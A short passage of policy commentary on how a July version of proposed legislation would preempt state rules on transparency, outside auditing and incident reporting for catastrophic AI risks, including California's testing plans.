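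The July version would weaken another protection by stopping states from adding new duties on transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. That would probably block California's plans for mandatory independent testing, though perhaps not its shutdown power. One national rule would be simpler for companies, but if the federal official in charge were careless or captured by the industry, states would have fewer ways to compensate.
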